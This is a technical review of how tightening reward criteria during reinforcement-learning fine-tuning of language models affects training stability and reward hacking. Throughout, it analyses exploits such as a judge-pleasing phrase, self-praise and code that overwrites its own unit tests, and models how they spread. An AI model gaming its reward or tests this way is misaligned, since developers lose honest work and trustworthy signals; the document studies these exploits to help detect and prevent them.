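# Tightening reward criteria during reinforcement learning fine-tuning: effects on reward hacking and training stability

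## What it means to tighten a reward during training

In reinforcement learning (RL) fine-tuning, a language model writes responses, a scoring procedure gives each response a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers often make the scoring stricter during training by raising the score a response has to reach, subtracting points for a bad habit, rewriting the scoring criteria, or bringing in a new scoring model. They make some of these changes all at once, between two updates to the model, and phase in others over many updates. The pace may matter, because a model that abruptly stops earning reward could start to behave erratically or use tricks that score well but accomplish nothing.

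### Policies, rollouts and rewards

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a training sequence in which RL usually comes last. The model first learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text, then learns to imitate example responses to instructions, and then goes through RL. In the RL stage, the model is the *policy*, a probability distribution over responses, and a *rollout* is one response sampled from it during training. The reward is typically given once, at the end of the rollout, for the whole response. The *criterion* is what a response must satisfy to earn reward at a given moment in training, and the *pass rate* is the share of current rollouts that satisfy it.

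When a program can check the answer, developers use a verifiable reward, such as whether the final number matches the known solution or the code passes its unit tests. No such check exists for tasks like counselling or fiction, so many developers use a *reward model*, which is trained to score responses in place of human judges. People compare pairs of responses, and developers fit the model so that the difference between two scores predicts which response people prefer. The usual assumption is that people prefer response A to response B with probability σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the score and σ is the logistic function, so equal scores mean even odds.

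A third option is to have a language model judge responses against a *rubric*, a written list of weighted criteria. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, ask that each criterion be explicit and that a judge can verify it independently of the others. Rubrics can be quite detailed. For HealthBench, a medical benchmark, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 dialogues, nearly ten per dialogue.

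Many current training runs use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) to turn rewards into updates. For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of rollouts and calculates each rollout's *advantage*, which is its reward minus the group's average. The update makes rollouts with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. If every rollout in the group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the rewards for that prompt don't change the policy.

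Developers may also add a *KL penalty*, which lowers the reward as the policy moves away from a reference model, usually the model as it stood before RL. The penalty is based on Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Training then maximises the average reward minus β times the divergence, where β sets the strength of the penalty. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) explain in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a reward model's scores are most trustworthy near the initial policy, because the reward model learns from responses that policy wrote. The penalty also slows learning, and several recent projects with rule-based rewards have dropped it.

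### Reward hacking and overoptimisation

Each of these rewards stands in for something developers cannot measure directly. *Reward hacking* means earning high reward in a way that does not serve the reward's intended purpose, and an *exploit* is a particular behaviour a policy uses to do this. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Early in training, a high score tends to reflect real quality. Further optimisation moves the policy toward kinds of response that were rare in the evaluator's training data, where superficial features can dominate the score.

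Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a model to write a counsellor's next reply, using a reward model built from clinical psychologists' preferences. Over 200 training steps, the share of replies opening with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. The opening is harmless in a single reply but becomes a problem when most replies use it. The reward model's score rose throughout, while the policy's score on MindEval, a separate benchmark of mental health conversations, peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.37.

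That divergence, in which training keeps raising an imperfect reward while a more trusted score falls, is called *overoptimisation*. Researchers call the trusted score the *gold reward* and keep it out of training so they can use it to detect when the training reward has become misleading. MindEval served as the gold reward here.

*Instability* means sharp swings or collapse in the reward, the diversity of responses or the policy updates. It is separate from reward hacking and can occur without any exploit. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reports that training collapsed quickly when each recorded interaction was split into several training samples that shared a long opening. Using only one sample per interaction fixed the problem. The project also encountered reward hacking through self-praise, and countered it with a rule-based check that is unaffected by a judge's biases. The two problems can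 also occur together. In *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025), training against certain reward models raised the reward rapidly while responses grew repetitive and accuracy declined.

### Why developers tighten at all

The most common technical reason to tighten a reward is *saturation*, the state in which nearly all rollouts meet the criterion, so that it no longer separates better from worse. Under GRPO, a saturated prompt yields no update. Koyluoglu (2026) reports in *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* that about half of rollouts on standard maths datasets fall in groups with identical rewards. That figure includes groups in which every answer is wrong, and a stricter criterion would only add to those. Rubrics also saturate. Chen and colleagues describe SibylSense, a system that keeps a memory bank of criteria and replaces the saturated ones.

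Developers may also change a reward because the policy is exploiting it. If they notice that most replies begin with "Okay", for example, they will want to stop rewarding that opening. Even without a specific exploit, a reward model becomes less accurate as the policy's responses move away from those the reward model was trained on. Ackermann and colleagues note that developers can retrain the reward model on fresh responses, at some expense.

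Tightening the reward on response length can also save computation and memory, because a policy that already solves its problems in 8,000 tokens may be able to solve them in 4,000.

Starting training with the strict criteria can fail because a weak policy may never meet them. Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) observe in *RHyVE* that a reward suited to late training can be too sparse or too sharp for a poor policy to start learning from, while a forgiving reward that helps early on can later diverge from the real goal.

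### Four ways to make a criterion stricter

A *tightening schedule* is the timing, size and form of successive changes that make the reward criterion stricter. A change is *abrupt* if it happens in full between one training update and the next, and *phased* if it is spread over many updates or several smaller steps. These changes take four main forms.

Developers can tighten a reward by raising a threshold or lowering a limit. ThinkPrune, a method that Yang and colleagues describe, gives zero reward to any response longer than a fixed number of tokens and lowers that number from one training round to the next. In robotics, the system in *Learning Adaptable Dexterous Skills via Hybrid Dexterous Mimicking* (2026) starts with limits for ending a failed attempt that are about 1.4 times as loose as the final ones and gradually narrows them. Withdrawing partial credit has much the same effect.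 DELTA-Code, a method for training on programming tasks, first rewards each unit test passed and later rewards only fully correct programs. *DocPO* (2026) does something similar without a visible threshold by raising a response's match score to a power that grows during training. Scores of 0.9 and 0.8 earn rewards of 0.9 and 0.8 at a power of 1 but about 0.73 and 0.51 at a power of 3, so a near miss loses proportionally more reward.

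They can also add a reward term or change its weight. Baldo and colleagues subtract half a point for each listed bad habit that a judge finds in a reply, and a habit added to the list incurs the full penalty from the next batch. *Heterogeneous Self-Play for Realistic Highway Traffic Simulation* (2026) changes the weights gradually, increasing simulated drivers' penalties for collisions and leaving the road as training proceeds, while reducing a bonus for making progress to zero. However quickly a new term is introduced, it adds a risk because, as Yang and colleagues point out, it gives the policy something else to exploit.

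It is harder to say whether a rewritten rubric is stricter overall. OnlineRubrics, another system in Chen and colleagues' survey, compares the current policy's outputs with those of a reference policy at each training step and derives new criteria from the differences. The revised list may be stricter about one quality but omit another that the old list covered.

Replacing the reward model changes the scoring as a whole, including parts that developers didn't intend to change. Developers may know which new comparisons they trained the replacement on, but they cannot tell in advance which behaviours will lose reward. They can lower a token limit by a hundred tokens or a thousand, but they can control the size of a change in reward model only by blending the new model's scores with the old model's and shifting the weights.

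### Harder tasks are a different matter

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) names three components of reinforcement learning post-training: a base model, a reward function and a set of prompts. Tightening changes the reward function. Much research on "curriculum learning" instead changes the prompts, moving from easy problems to hard ones while keeping the same criteria for a correct answer.

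Koyluoglu's method and the curriculum in *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far* (2026) are both of this kind. Koyluoglu's method predicts which prompts will produce a mix of right and wrong answers and trains on those, which increased the accuracy gained from training by about 32% on a maths task. In the curriculum experiments, across three random seeds, moving from medium problems to moderately harder ones worked better than staying with medium problems, but moving to even harder ones consistently lowered performance.

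That last result is only partly evidence about the effects of making reward criteria too strict. Harder problems and stricter criteria both lower the pass rate, so both can leave the policy with too few successful examples. But a curriculum of harder tasks doesn't change which responses earn reward on a given prompt, while a stricter criterion takes reward away from responses the policy has already learned to give. Any effect that depends on this loss of reward will not show up in experiments that change only the problems.

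Some systems tighten the reward and change the environment at the same time, which makes it hard to attribute their results to either change. The highway simulation increases traffic density as its penalties grow, and the dexterous manipulation system restores normal gravity and friction while it narrows its limits.

### The hypothesis

The hypothesis under examination is that raising the criterion abruptly deprives the policy of reward and pushes it toward exploits. Responses that used to pass would now fail, and the few rollouts that still earned reward would drive the updates. If some of those succeeded by a trick, training would amplify the trick. Raising the criterion in phases would leave enough legitimate successes at each step for the policy to learn from.

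Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, comes close to stating this, warning that "abrupt or unmonitored changes" to a reward can "encourage reward loopholes". The warning is practical advice from lecture notes and is not backed by an experiment. Lee also mentions a risk to the critic, the component of many robotics algorithms that predicts future reward, because its targets shift when the reward changes. This risk does not apply to GRPO, which has no critic.

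The analogy comes from *shaping*, in which animal trainers and experimental psychologists build a behaviour by reinforcing closer and closer approximations to it. Each time the trainer raises the standard, an approximation that used to earn food no longer does, and the animal may respond with an extinction burst, a temporary increase in the unrewarded behaviour.

In theory, even small changes to a reward may not be safe. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) shows that, unless strong conditions make the best action unique, a slight change in the reward can abruptly change the optimal policy. Tightening the reward gradually therefore does not guarantee that behaviour will change gradually, although the result concerns the policy that training would eventually reach and reveals little about the next few updates. Constant adjustment caused a different problem in *Regime-Conditional Stabilisation of LLM-Augmented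 Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), where a language model kept revising the reward weights for a team of learning agents, and the reward changed faster than the agents' value estimates could follow.

### A dip, a burst or a lasting exploit

Three quite different things can follow a tightening, and people easily mistake one for another.

A temporary drop in reward often occurs only because the same answers are being scored more strictly. Suppose that all of a policy's answers are correct, 80% of them fit within 4,000 tokens, and 50% fit within 3,000. Lowering the limit from 4,000 to 3,000 immediately reduces average reward from 0.8 to 0.5, although the policy has not changed. If the policy then learns to write shorter answers, the reward recovers.

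A passing burst of unusual behaviour is a change in the policy's responses, such as odd formats, repetition or sudden swings in length, that fades within some number of updates. Average reward may barely change, so someone has to look at the rollouts to notice the burst. It may even help, since a policy that varies its responses is more likely to produce one that meets the new standard.

An exploit that still earns reward under the new criterion persists. The training reward can then fall and recover just as it does during healthy adaptation. Only a gold reward or a direct count of the suspect behaviour can distinguish the two cases.

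No published experiment appears to vary only how abruptly a language model's reward changes and then measure reward hacking. Even in robotics, *Decoupling Task and Behavior* (2026) finds few earlier studies that change the true reward during training, and one of those concluded that the practice was largely ineffective.

In one of the closest direct comparisons, Wu and colleagues trained a simulated robot on a cabinet task, first with a forgiving reward and then with one closer to the real goal. Over eight random seeds, a hard switch between the rewards reached an average peak success score of 0.389 and ended at 0.163. A version that smoothed the switch, using the old critic's value estimates as a guide, peaked at 0.314 and ended at 0.036. The hard switch did better, but results varied widely between seeds. The smoothing also added a signal that may have been stale, whereas a true phased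 change would have moved slowly from one reward to the other. The scores measure task success, so they don't show whether either method made exploits more common.

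## What a higher criterion does to the learning signal

When the reward is pass or fail, a policy trained with GRPO learns from a prompt only if some of its rollouts pass and others fail. A stricter criterion lowers the pass rate, which changes how often prompts produce this mix and how much each passing rollout affects the update. It can also change which kinds of response pass, and exploits may then make up a larger share of the passes.

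### Groups that give no update

Suppose GRPO samples G rollouts for a prompt, and each passes independently with probability p. All of them pass with probability p^G, and all fail with probability (1 − p)^G. In both cases every advantage is zero, so the group provides a learning signal with probability 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G.

*THINKPRUNE* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a group size of G = 16 when tightening a token limit. At that size, about 97% of groups are informative when the pass rate is 80%, and about 28% are when it is 2%. The formula is symmetrical, so the figure is also about 28% at a pass rate of 98%. Tightening the criterion until the pass rate drops from 98% to 80% therefore more than triples the chance of an update, but tightening it further, until the pass rate is 2%, loses all of that gain.

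*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) applies the formula to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 maths problems with recorded pass rates for a small Llama model. By the formula, 44% of groups are uninformative at G = 8, 32% at G = 16 and 17% at G = 64. Drawing groups directly from the recorded attempts gave almost the same figures at the smaller sizes. The model had solved 7.2% of the problems in all 64 of its attempts and 4.0% in none. A stricter criterion could make some of the always-solved problems useful again. Larger groups and a better choice of prompts don't help with the never-solved ones because, as Koyluoglu points out, no sampling method can produce an update from a prompt that the policy never passes.

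Failing groups seem to go with poor results. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) compared two versions of GRPO at many points in training and reported a correlation of −0.86 between the share of problems on which every rollout failed and the model's relative performance. Weaker models fail more problems anyway, so the correlation doesn't show how much of the harm comes from missing updates.

A common remedy is to discard groups whose rewards are all the same and sample replacements, as the GRPO variant DAPO does. *EP-GRPO* (2026) also describes RL-ZVP, which constructs advantages for such groups from the policy's uncertainty about each token. Replacement restores the number of useful groups but not their quality. At a pass rate of 2%, training must sample about 3.6 groups of 16 responses for every one it keeps, and 86% of the groups it keeps contain exactly one pass. After a severe tightening,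 a full batch would therefore consist mostly of groups in which a single response determines what the policy learns to do more often.

### The weight of a rare pass

Standard GRPO subtracts the group's average reward and then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The division is what gives rare passes so much weight. If k of the G rollouts pass, the average reward is k/G and the standard deviation is √(k(G − k))/G. Subtracting one and dividing by the other gives

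- √((G − k)/k) as the advantage of each passing rollout, and
- −√(k/(G − k)) as the advantage of each failing one.

In a large group, k/G is close to the pass rate p, so a passing rollout's advantage is about √((1 − p)/p), which is 0.5 when p is 80% and 7 when p is 2%. In a group of 16, a passing rollout's advantage can be at most √(G − 1), or about 3.9, which happens when it is the only one to pass. Each of the 15 failures then gets about −0.26. If no rollout passes, every advantage is zero.

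GRPO normally clips its updates, which limits the incentive to change a response's probability too far at once. Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026) note in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* that clipping does little to reduce this weight, because it bounds the change in probability and does not alter the advantage.

A group's update can be small even when one rollout has a large advantage. Bay and Yearick prove that the update equals the standard deviation of the group's rewards multiplied by the difference between two average directions, one that makes the passing responses more likely and one that makes the failing responses more likely. The standard deviation is 0.5 when the group splits evenly and 0.24 when one rollout of 16 passes, so, other things being equal, a group with a lone pass moves the policy about half as far as an evenly split group. But the lone pass is the only response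 that gets reinforced, and if it is an exploit, nothing else in the group offsets it.

Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, makes the update from a group with one passing response less than a quarter as large as the update from an evenly split group. Bay and Yearick compared Dr. GRPO with standard GRPO in a simulation of 6,000 prompts, each modeled as a single adjustable pass probability. The hardest quarter of the prompts reached an average pass rate of 99% with standard GRPO and 88% with Dr. GRPO. Dividing by the standard deviation should therefore help a policy recover after the criterion is tightened. However, the simulation didn't distinguish genuine passes from exploits, and the same division would also make an exploit grow faster.

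Wang, Basu and colleagues examined the related problem of answers that are correct by luck. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a policy that fails to reason its way to the answer still has a one-in-four chance of guessing it. GRPO gives a lucky guess the same advantage as a reasoned answer. If reasoning succeeds 60% of the time, it produces about 86% of the correct answers, but if it succeeds 1% of the time, it produces about 4% of them.

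Their alternative, SignBalance, gives every pass the same advantage, however rare passes are in its group. Wang, Basu and colleagues trained a model with half a billion parameters on maths problems and found that average accuracy over eight benchmarks was 36.6% with SignBalance and 34.2% with GRPO. SignBalance scored higher than GRPO on all four benchmarks with a small set of possible answers, but lower on MATH-500, where answers are open (53.6% against 56.6%). These results give only modest support to the idea that rare lucky passes distort GRPO's learning signal, because DAPO, which keeps the usual weighting, averaged 36.3%.

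### An exploit that passes at every threshold

An example with invented numbers shows how this could affect reward hacking. Suppose 60% of a policy's rollouts pass legitimately and another 0.5% pass through an exploit, such as a phrase that always gets full marks from a judge model. The developers then raise the threshold until only 1% of rollouts pass legitimately, but the exploit still works every time.

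The change raises the share of passes that are exploits from 0.8% (0.5 of every 60.5) to 33% (0.5 of every 1.5). After the change, a batch of 64 prompts with 16 rollouts each would contain about 15 passes, of which five would be exploits. The average advantage of an exploiting rollout would also rise, from about 0.8 to about 3.6.

After the tightening, most of the honest responses that used to earn the reward no longer do. The exploit is no more common than before, still appearing in one rollout in 200, and it receives the same larger advantage as the honest responses that still pass.

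How realistic this is depends on the exploit. An exploit that fools the checker, such as code that overwrites its own unit tests, may well keep working at any threshold, but one that depends on the part of the criterion that developers are tightening may stop working. For example, if a policy earns reward by padding its answers, a strict length limit would remove the exploit along with some legitimate passes.

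In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) model GRPO with a checker that makes mistakes. In their model, if good responses pass more often than bad ones, training eventually drives out the bad ones, and the mistakes only slow this down. This might make exploits seem less worrying. When they trained a language model to write Python with deliberately corrupted rewards, accuracy rose or fell as the theory predicted.

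But Rad and colleagues' model gives every bad response the same chance of passing by mistake, whereas an exploit passes every time. In the example above, the strict checker looks excellent by their measure because it wrongly passes only about 0.5% of the bad responses, yet a third of the responses it rewards are still exploits.

### Why the schedule might not matter

In the simplest account of training, tightening the criterion in small steps leads to exactly the same result as tightening it in one jump, even if honest passes outnumber exploits at every step.

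If training only removes the responses that fail and keeps the relative probabilities of those that pass, then once every rollout passes, the policy is the original one conditioned on passing. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) calls this distribution the filtered model and shows that it is the closest to the original model in KL divergence among all distributions that always pass.

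If each new criterion accepts only a subset of the responses the previous one accepted, conditioning on each in turn gives the same distribution as conditioning on the last one alone. The exploit and the best honest responses pass at every stage, so their ratio stays at its initial value of one to two.

The table compares raising the threshold in one jump with raising it in three steps, using the same simple model. The three steps use thresholds that 20%, 5% and then 1% of the original policy's rollouts would meet without reward hacking, and training continues at each step until every rollout passes.

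| Change of criterion | Pass rate just after the change | Informative groups (G = 16) | Exploit share once all rollouts pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| One jump to the 1% threshold | 1.5% | 21% | 33% |
| Step to the 20% threshold | 20.5% | 97% | 2.4% |
| Step to the 5% threshold | 26.8% | 99% | 9.1% |
| Step to the 1% threshold | 27.3% | 99% | 33% |

Raising the criterion in steps keeps nearly all groups informative, so training is likely to be faster and less noisy. However, the steps only delay exploitation of the reward, which is rare after the early steps but reaches a third of rollouts by the end.

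Adding a KL penalty leads to the same conclusion. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best policy under the penalty gives each response y the probability

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where π₀ is the reference model, r is the reward, β is the strength of the penalty and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. They interpret this as Bayesian updating, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

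Dymetman proves that π* is the unique best policy by showing that, for any policy q, the average reward minus the penalty equals β times (log Z − KL(q ‖ π*)). Z doesn't depend on q, and the divergence is zero when q equals π* and positive otherwise. The formula contains the current reward and the reference model, but no earlier reward. The exploit and an honest pass both earn a reward of 1, so the penalty multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, and they stay in the ratio of one to two.

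The penalty does affect how many rollouts pass. In the example, the best policy under the strict criterion passes 99.7% of the time with β = 0.1, but only 10% of the time with β = 0.5. The best policy under the old criterion passes 92% of the time with β = 0.5. If the penalty is too strong for the new criterion, phasing it in will not help, because even the best policy mostly fails.

Both arguments describe where training would end up if it ran to completion with exact updates. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that practical algorithms, including GRPO, only approximate the KL-penalised objective. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) is closer to practice because it analyses GRPO's sequence of updates. Under mild assumptions, the pass rate converges to a fixed value higher than the reference model's, and it stays near that value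 if the errors in each update are small. A real run may stop before the pass rate converges, or its errors may be large enough to keep the pass rate away from that value.

### What makes the schedule matter after all

The equivalence fails if the policy becomes more skilled between steps. A language model produces all its responses with the same parameters, so practice at writing fairly good answers may also make excellent ones more likely. After the second step in the table, exploits account for 9.1% of rollouts, and honest responses good enough for the final threshold account for 18.2%. If training also doubled the number of those honest responses, the final exploit share would be 20% instead of 33%. But if it doubled the exploits, the final share would be 50%. Phasing in a change therefore helps only if the policy improves faster at honest responses than at the exploit.

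It is unclear how much new skill to expect from training. In Rad and colleagues' model, training can never create a kind of response that starts with zero probability. *F-GRPO* (Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2026) reports that experimental studies still disagree. Some find that RL with verifiable rewards mainly concentrates a model on solutions it could already produce, while others find that long or carefully scaled training extends what the model can solve. The case for small steps is stronger if the second group is right.

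Finite samples also matter. The reweighting argument assumes that training sees every response in proportion to its probability, but a group of 16 often misses a rare one. Plyusov and colleagues derive the chance that a group produces an update without containing any response of a particular passing kind. If all passes together have probability μ and that kind has probability τ, the chance with N rollouts is

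(1 − τ)^N − (μ − τ)^N − (1 − μ)^N.

The first term is the probability that the group contains no rollouts of that kind. The other two terms remove the groups in which every rollout passes or every rollout fails.

In the example, the formula gives the chance that a group rewards the exploit but no honest response. This happens in 6.6% of groups just after the single jump, or 31% of the informative ones. It happens in 0.3% of groups just after the first of the three steps and in 3.4% just after the last. These chance draws roughly balance out over many prompts, but they may not for an individual prompt, because an update that rewards only the exploit makes the exploit more likely to appear in the next group.

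This kind of feedback can also reduce the diversity of responses. Plyusov and colleagues use a simplified model in which each response has its own adjustable score. The size of a response's update is proportional to its current probability, so if two responses earn the same reward, the more common one gains faster. Rad and colleagues show that with GRPO one response eventually ends up with all the probability. Among the good responses in their model, the one that was most likely at the start prevails, so training doesn't preserve the relative probabilities of passing responses even when the checker is perfect.

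This winner-take-all effect could make the schedule matter a great deal, but whether it favors the exploit depends on how the honest responses are distributed. Suppose the 1% of rollouts that pass honestly after the jump are split among ten solutions, each with a probability of 0.1%. The exploit, at 0.5%, would then be the most common passing response and would tend to displace the others, even though honest passes outnumber exploits two to one. Under the old criterion, a common honest solution might have had a probability of 20% and displaced the exploit.

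That is a reason to train longer on the lenient criterion before tightening it. But the common solution might fail the strict criterion, and by then it would have replaced the rarer honest solutions.

Plyusov and colleagues simulated 128,000 possible responses, of which 10,000 were correct. The total probability of a correct response rose at every group size, but at intermediate sizes most of the correct responses became less likely as training concentrated probability on a few of them. Very small groups rarely produced updates, and very large ones sampled enough of the correct responses to preserve them.

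Their proposed remedy gives less weight to groups in which most rollouts pass. With a 7-billion-parameter model and groups of eight, this raised the share of maths problems solved at least once in 256 attempts from 64.1% to 70.3%. Preserving rare solutions could help a policy meet a stricter criterion later. But after the criterion is tightened sharply, the same weighting favours groups with few passes, whether those passes are genuine or come from reward hacking.

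Studies of entropy, which measures how evenly a policy spreads probability over possible next tokens, suggest a drawback to tightening too late. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) finds that training on tokens with positive advantages is the main cause of entropy collapse, in which the policy concentrates on very few options. *UloRL* (2025) attributes the collapse more narrowly to tokens in passing responses that the policy already predicts with high confidence. Leaving those tokens out of training made entropy rise instead of fall in all three models tested.

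A policy that spends many updates on a nearly saturated criterion may therefore have little variety left in its outputs when the criterion changes. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) attributes entropy collapse partly to curricula that fail to build up difficulty gradually. However, its experiments concern harder problems and did not measure how a policy adapts to a tightened reward.

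A KL penalty preserves less diversity than the formula for the best policy suggests. The formula holds only if the model can represent the ideal distribution exactly. Dymetman argues that when it can't, lowering β pushes training toward a few outputs that pass reliably, and the original model's variety is lost. In a toy example with five possible outputs, one distribution passed 98% of the time but put most of its weight on a single output, while a more varied one passed 93% of the time. A sufficiently small β favoured the first. *ARMOR* (2026) attributes part of the problem to the direction of the usual KL penalty, which penalises a policy for producing responses that are unlikely under the reference model but not for abandoning likely ones. A policy can therefore settle on a few shortcuts with little penalty, provided the reference model already uses them.

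Earlier rewards can also have a lasting effect if developers reset the reference model to the current policy during training, as Ackermann and colleagues do, because the formula for the best policy then starts from a model that earlier criteria have shaped. In the pass-or-fail example, resetting alone would not change the ratio of exploits to the best honest responses, since both earn 1 at every stage. With graded rewards, it would matter. Suppose an earlier criterion scored the exploit 1 and an honest response 0.5, with β = 0.5. Training to the optimum would multiply the exploit's probability relative to the honest response by e, or about 2.7. Once the reference was reset to that policy, scoring the two equally would not undo the increase.

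Finally, developers can fix the reward between steps. If they discover the exploit after the first step, when it accounts for 2.4% of rollouts, they can stop rewarding it before tightening the criterion further. A random sample of 100 rollouts at that point would contain at least one example about 92% of the time, compared with 39% for the original policy.

Developers can still check passing rollouts for exploits after a jump. Immediately afterwards, a third of the passing rollouts are exploits, so reading ten of them would reveal at least one about 98% of the time. The outcome depends on whether developers look, and make the repair, before many more updates reinforce the exploit. Smaller steps give them more opportunities to do this but don't remove an exploit by themselves.

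### Stale value estimates

Sudden changes cause a separate problem for some training algorithms because they use estimates learned from the old reward. In proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an actor-critic method, at each token the critic predicts the reward the response will earn, and the advantage is roughly the actual reward minus that prediction.

In the running example, the critic has learned to predict an average reward of 0.605. Just after the jump, the correct average is 0.015, but the critic has not yet been trained on any rewards under the new criterion. A failing rollout therefore receives an advantage of −0.605 instead of −0.015, a penalty about 40 times too large. A passing rollout receives 0.395 instead of 0.985. The average advantage is −0.59 instead of zero, so training lowers the probability of almost everything the policy writes, including responses that earned full reward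 one update earlier.

If developers instead lowered the pass rate by two percentage points at a time and let the critic adjust before the next step, the error at each step would be only 0.02.

In *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping*, Su, Liu and colleagues (2026) show that such an error does not bias the update if it depends only on the text written so far. In that case, it shifts the advantage of every possible next token equally. Because a policy's probabilities must sum to one, an equal shift has no effect on the update on average.

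The learning signal does become noisier. In the example, the mean squared advantage rises from about 0.015 to 0.36, roughly 25 times its proper value. Each batch contains only some of the possible responses, so large penalties on those can move the policy in a fairly arbitrary direction. Implementations that subtract the batch's average advantage would remove an error that is the same for every prompt, but not errors that differ between prompts.

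The cancellation also depends on a setting called λ, which controls how far the advantage relies on the critic's later predictions. It holds when λ = 1, where the advantage uses the actual final reward. Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, report that training from human feedback typically uses λ = 0.95. Their formula for the advantage at token t is

A(t) = Σ λ^l · (r(t+l) + V(t+l+1) − V(t+l)),

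where V is the critic's prediction and l counts forward from 0 to the end of the response.

Suppose the stale critic predicts 0.605 throughout a response that earns nothing. Successive predictions cancel until the final token, which receives the full penalty of −0.605, while a token 50 places earlier receives only about −0.05. Ending a response would therefore look much worse than continuing it, and the policy might start writing needlessly long responses. This follows from the formula and has not been tested, but a critic with flat predictions is realistic. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026), which used a fixed reward, found that a critic's predictions stayed comparatively flat within responses even when the true chance of success changed sharply.

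Yuan and colleagues observed a collapse caused by a different error in the critic. They initialized the critic from a reward model, which gave low scores to unfinished responses. Early tokens therefore received inflated advantages, and the policy learned to write shorter answers. Its accuracy on competition maths problems fell as soon as training began.

To fix this, they froze the policy and trained the critic on its responses until the critic's predictions were accurate. Together with separate values of λ for the policy and the critic, this raised the score on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination from 5.6 to 49.0. After tightening a reward, developers could likewise score fresh rollouts under the new criterion and retrain the critic on them before they resume updating the policy. This would let them change the criterion in one step without the sudden run of large negative advantages,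 but the low pass rate and any exploits would remain.

When every rollout fails the new criterion, GRPO makes no update, whereas PPO with an outdated critic would make large, noisy updates. Yang and colleagues report that methods without a critic have become the default for language models, partly because the critic is usually a full-sized model that doubles the memory needed. Critics are still standard in much of the rest of reinforcement learning, including robotics. Some of the instability that follows a sudden reward change in those areas may therefore not occur in a language model trained with GRPO.

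## How animal trainers decide when and how far to raise a criterion

Small steps can help a policy by giving it time to gain skill before the criterion rises again. Animal trainers depend on this kind of gain and have developed rules for when to raise a criterion and how far. Most of these rules come from experience. When experimenters varied the size and pace of the steps with pigeons, large, rapid steps worked best.

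### Shaping, step by step

Skinner's *How to Teach Animals* (1951) explains shaping with the example of a dog learning to hold its head high. The trainer picks a horizontal line on the far wall. The moment the dog's head rises above the line, the trainer makes a clicking sound and then gives the dog food. The dog's normal head movements sometimes clear the line by chance, and the food makes those movements more frequent. The trainer then picks a slightly higher line, which some of the dog's movements already clear because its usual head height has gone up, and repeats the process.

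In the simplest account of RL training, the model must already be able to produce a response that meets the final criterion when training starts. In shaping, rewarding an animal for reaching one height produces new movements around and above that height, and the trainer chooses which of them to reward next.

Skinner also described what to do when a step fails. To teach a dog to touch a cupboard handle with its nose, the trainer first rewards the dog for turning towards the cupboard and then only for moving closer. If the trainer withholds food for too long at this point, the dog may stop facing the cupboard, and the trainer has to go back and reward facing it again.

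According to *The World's First Look at Shaping* (Peterson, 2001), Skinner had probably never shaped a dog when he wrote this, though he had helped shape a pigeon to bowl a small wooden ball at toy pins in 1943. After he wrote it, a writer from *LOOK* magazine brought him a young Dalmatian called Agnes and asked him to make her run up a wall. Skinner taped stripes to the wall, rewarded jumps to higher and higher stripes, and had her doing it within 20 minutes. Peterson thinks he was lucky that Dalmatians jump readily and that the stripes, which he meant as a measuring aid, probably gave her a target. How quickly a learner can follow a rising criterion depends a good deal on what it already tends to do.

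Skinner's article also describes a case of shaping that goes wrong. A busy mother ignores her child's quiet requests and answers only when the child raises its voice. She gets used to each new level and then answers only louder calls, until the child is shouting. The criterion rises gradually, and the child succeeds often enough to keep going, as a trainer would want. A gradual increase gives no protection if the criterion measures the wrong thing, and it may even be an efficient way to teach an exploit that the learner would not have found in one step.

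### When to raise the criterion

Donaldson (2018), in *Dog Training 101*, gives the most explicit rule. The trainer works in sets of five attempts and counts the successes. The trainer moves on to the next step of a written plan after four or five successes, repeats the step after three, and goes back one step after two or fewer. If the dog fails the same advance twice, the trainer adds a step in between, so a dog that can stay put for five seconds but not ten would next try seven or eight. Donaldson argues that trainers who judge progress by feel tend to misjudge it, and that even those with the best instincts only match the counting rule.

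Five attempts are a small sample, though. The table shows how often the rule would lead to each decision if each attempt had the same independent chance of success. The last column uses the stricter version in Donaldson's glossary, in which the trainer advances only after five successes in five attempts.

| True success rate | Advance (4 or 5 right) | Repeat (3 right) | Go back (0 to 2 right) | Advance, if 5 of 5 required |
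|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 92% | 7% | 1% | 59% |
| 80% | 74% | 20% | 6% | 33% |
| 50% | 19% | 31% | 50% | 3% |
| 20% | 1% | 5% | 94% | under 1% |

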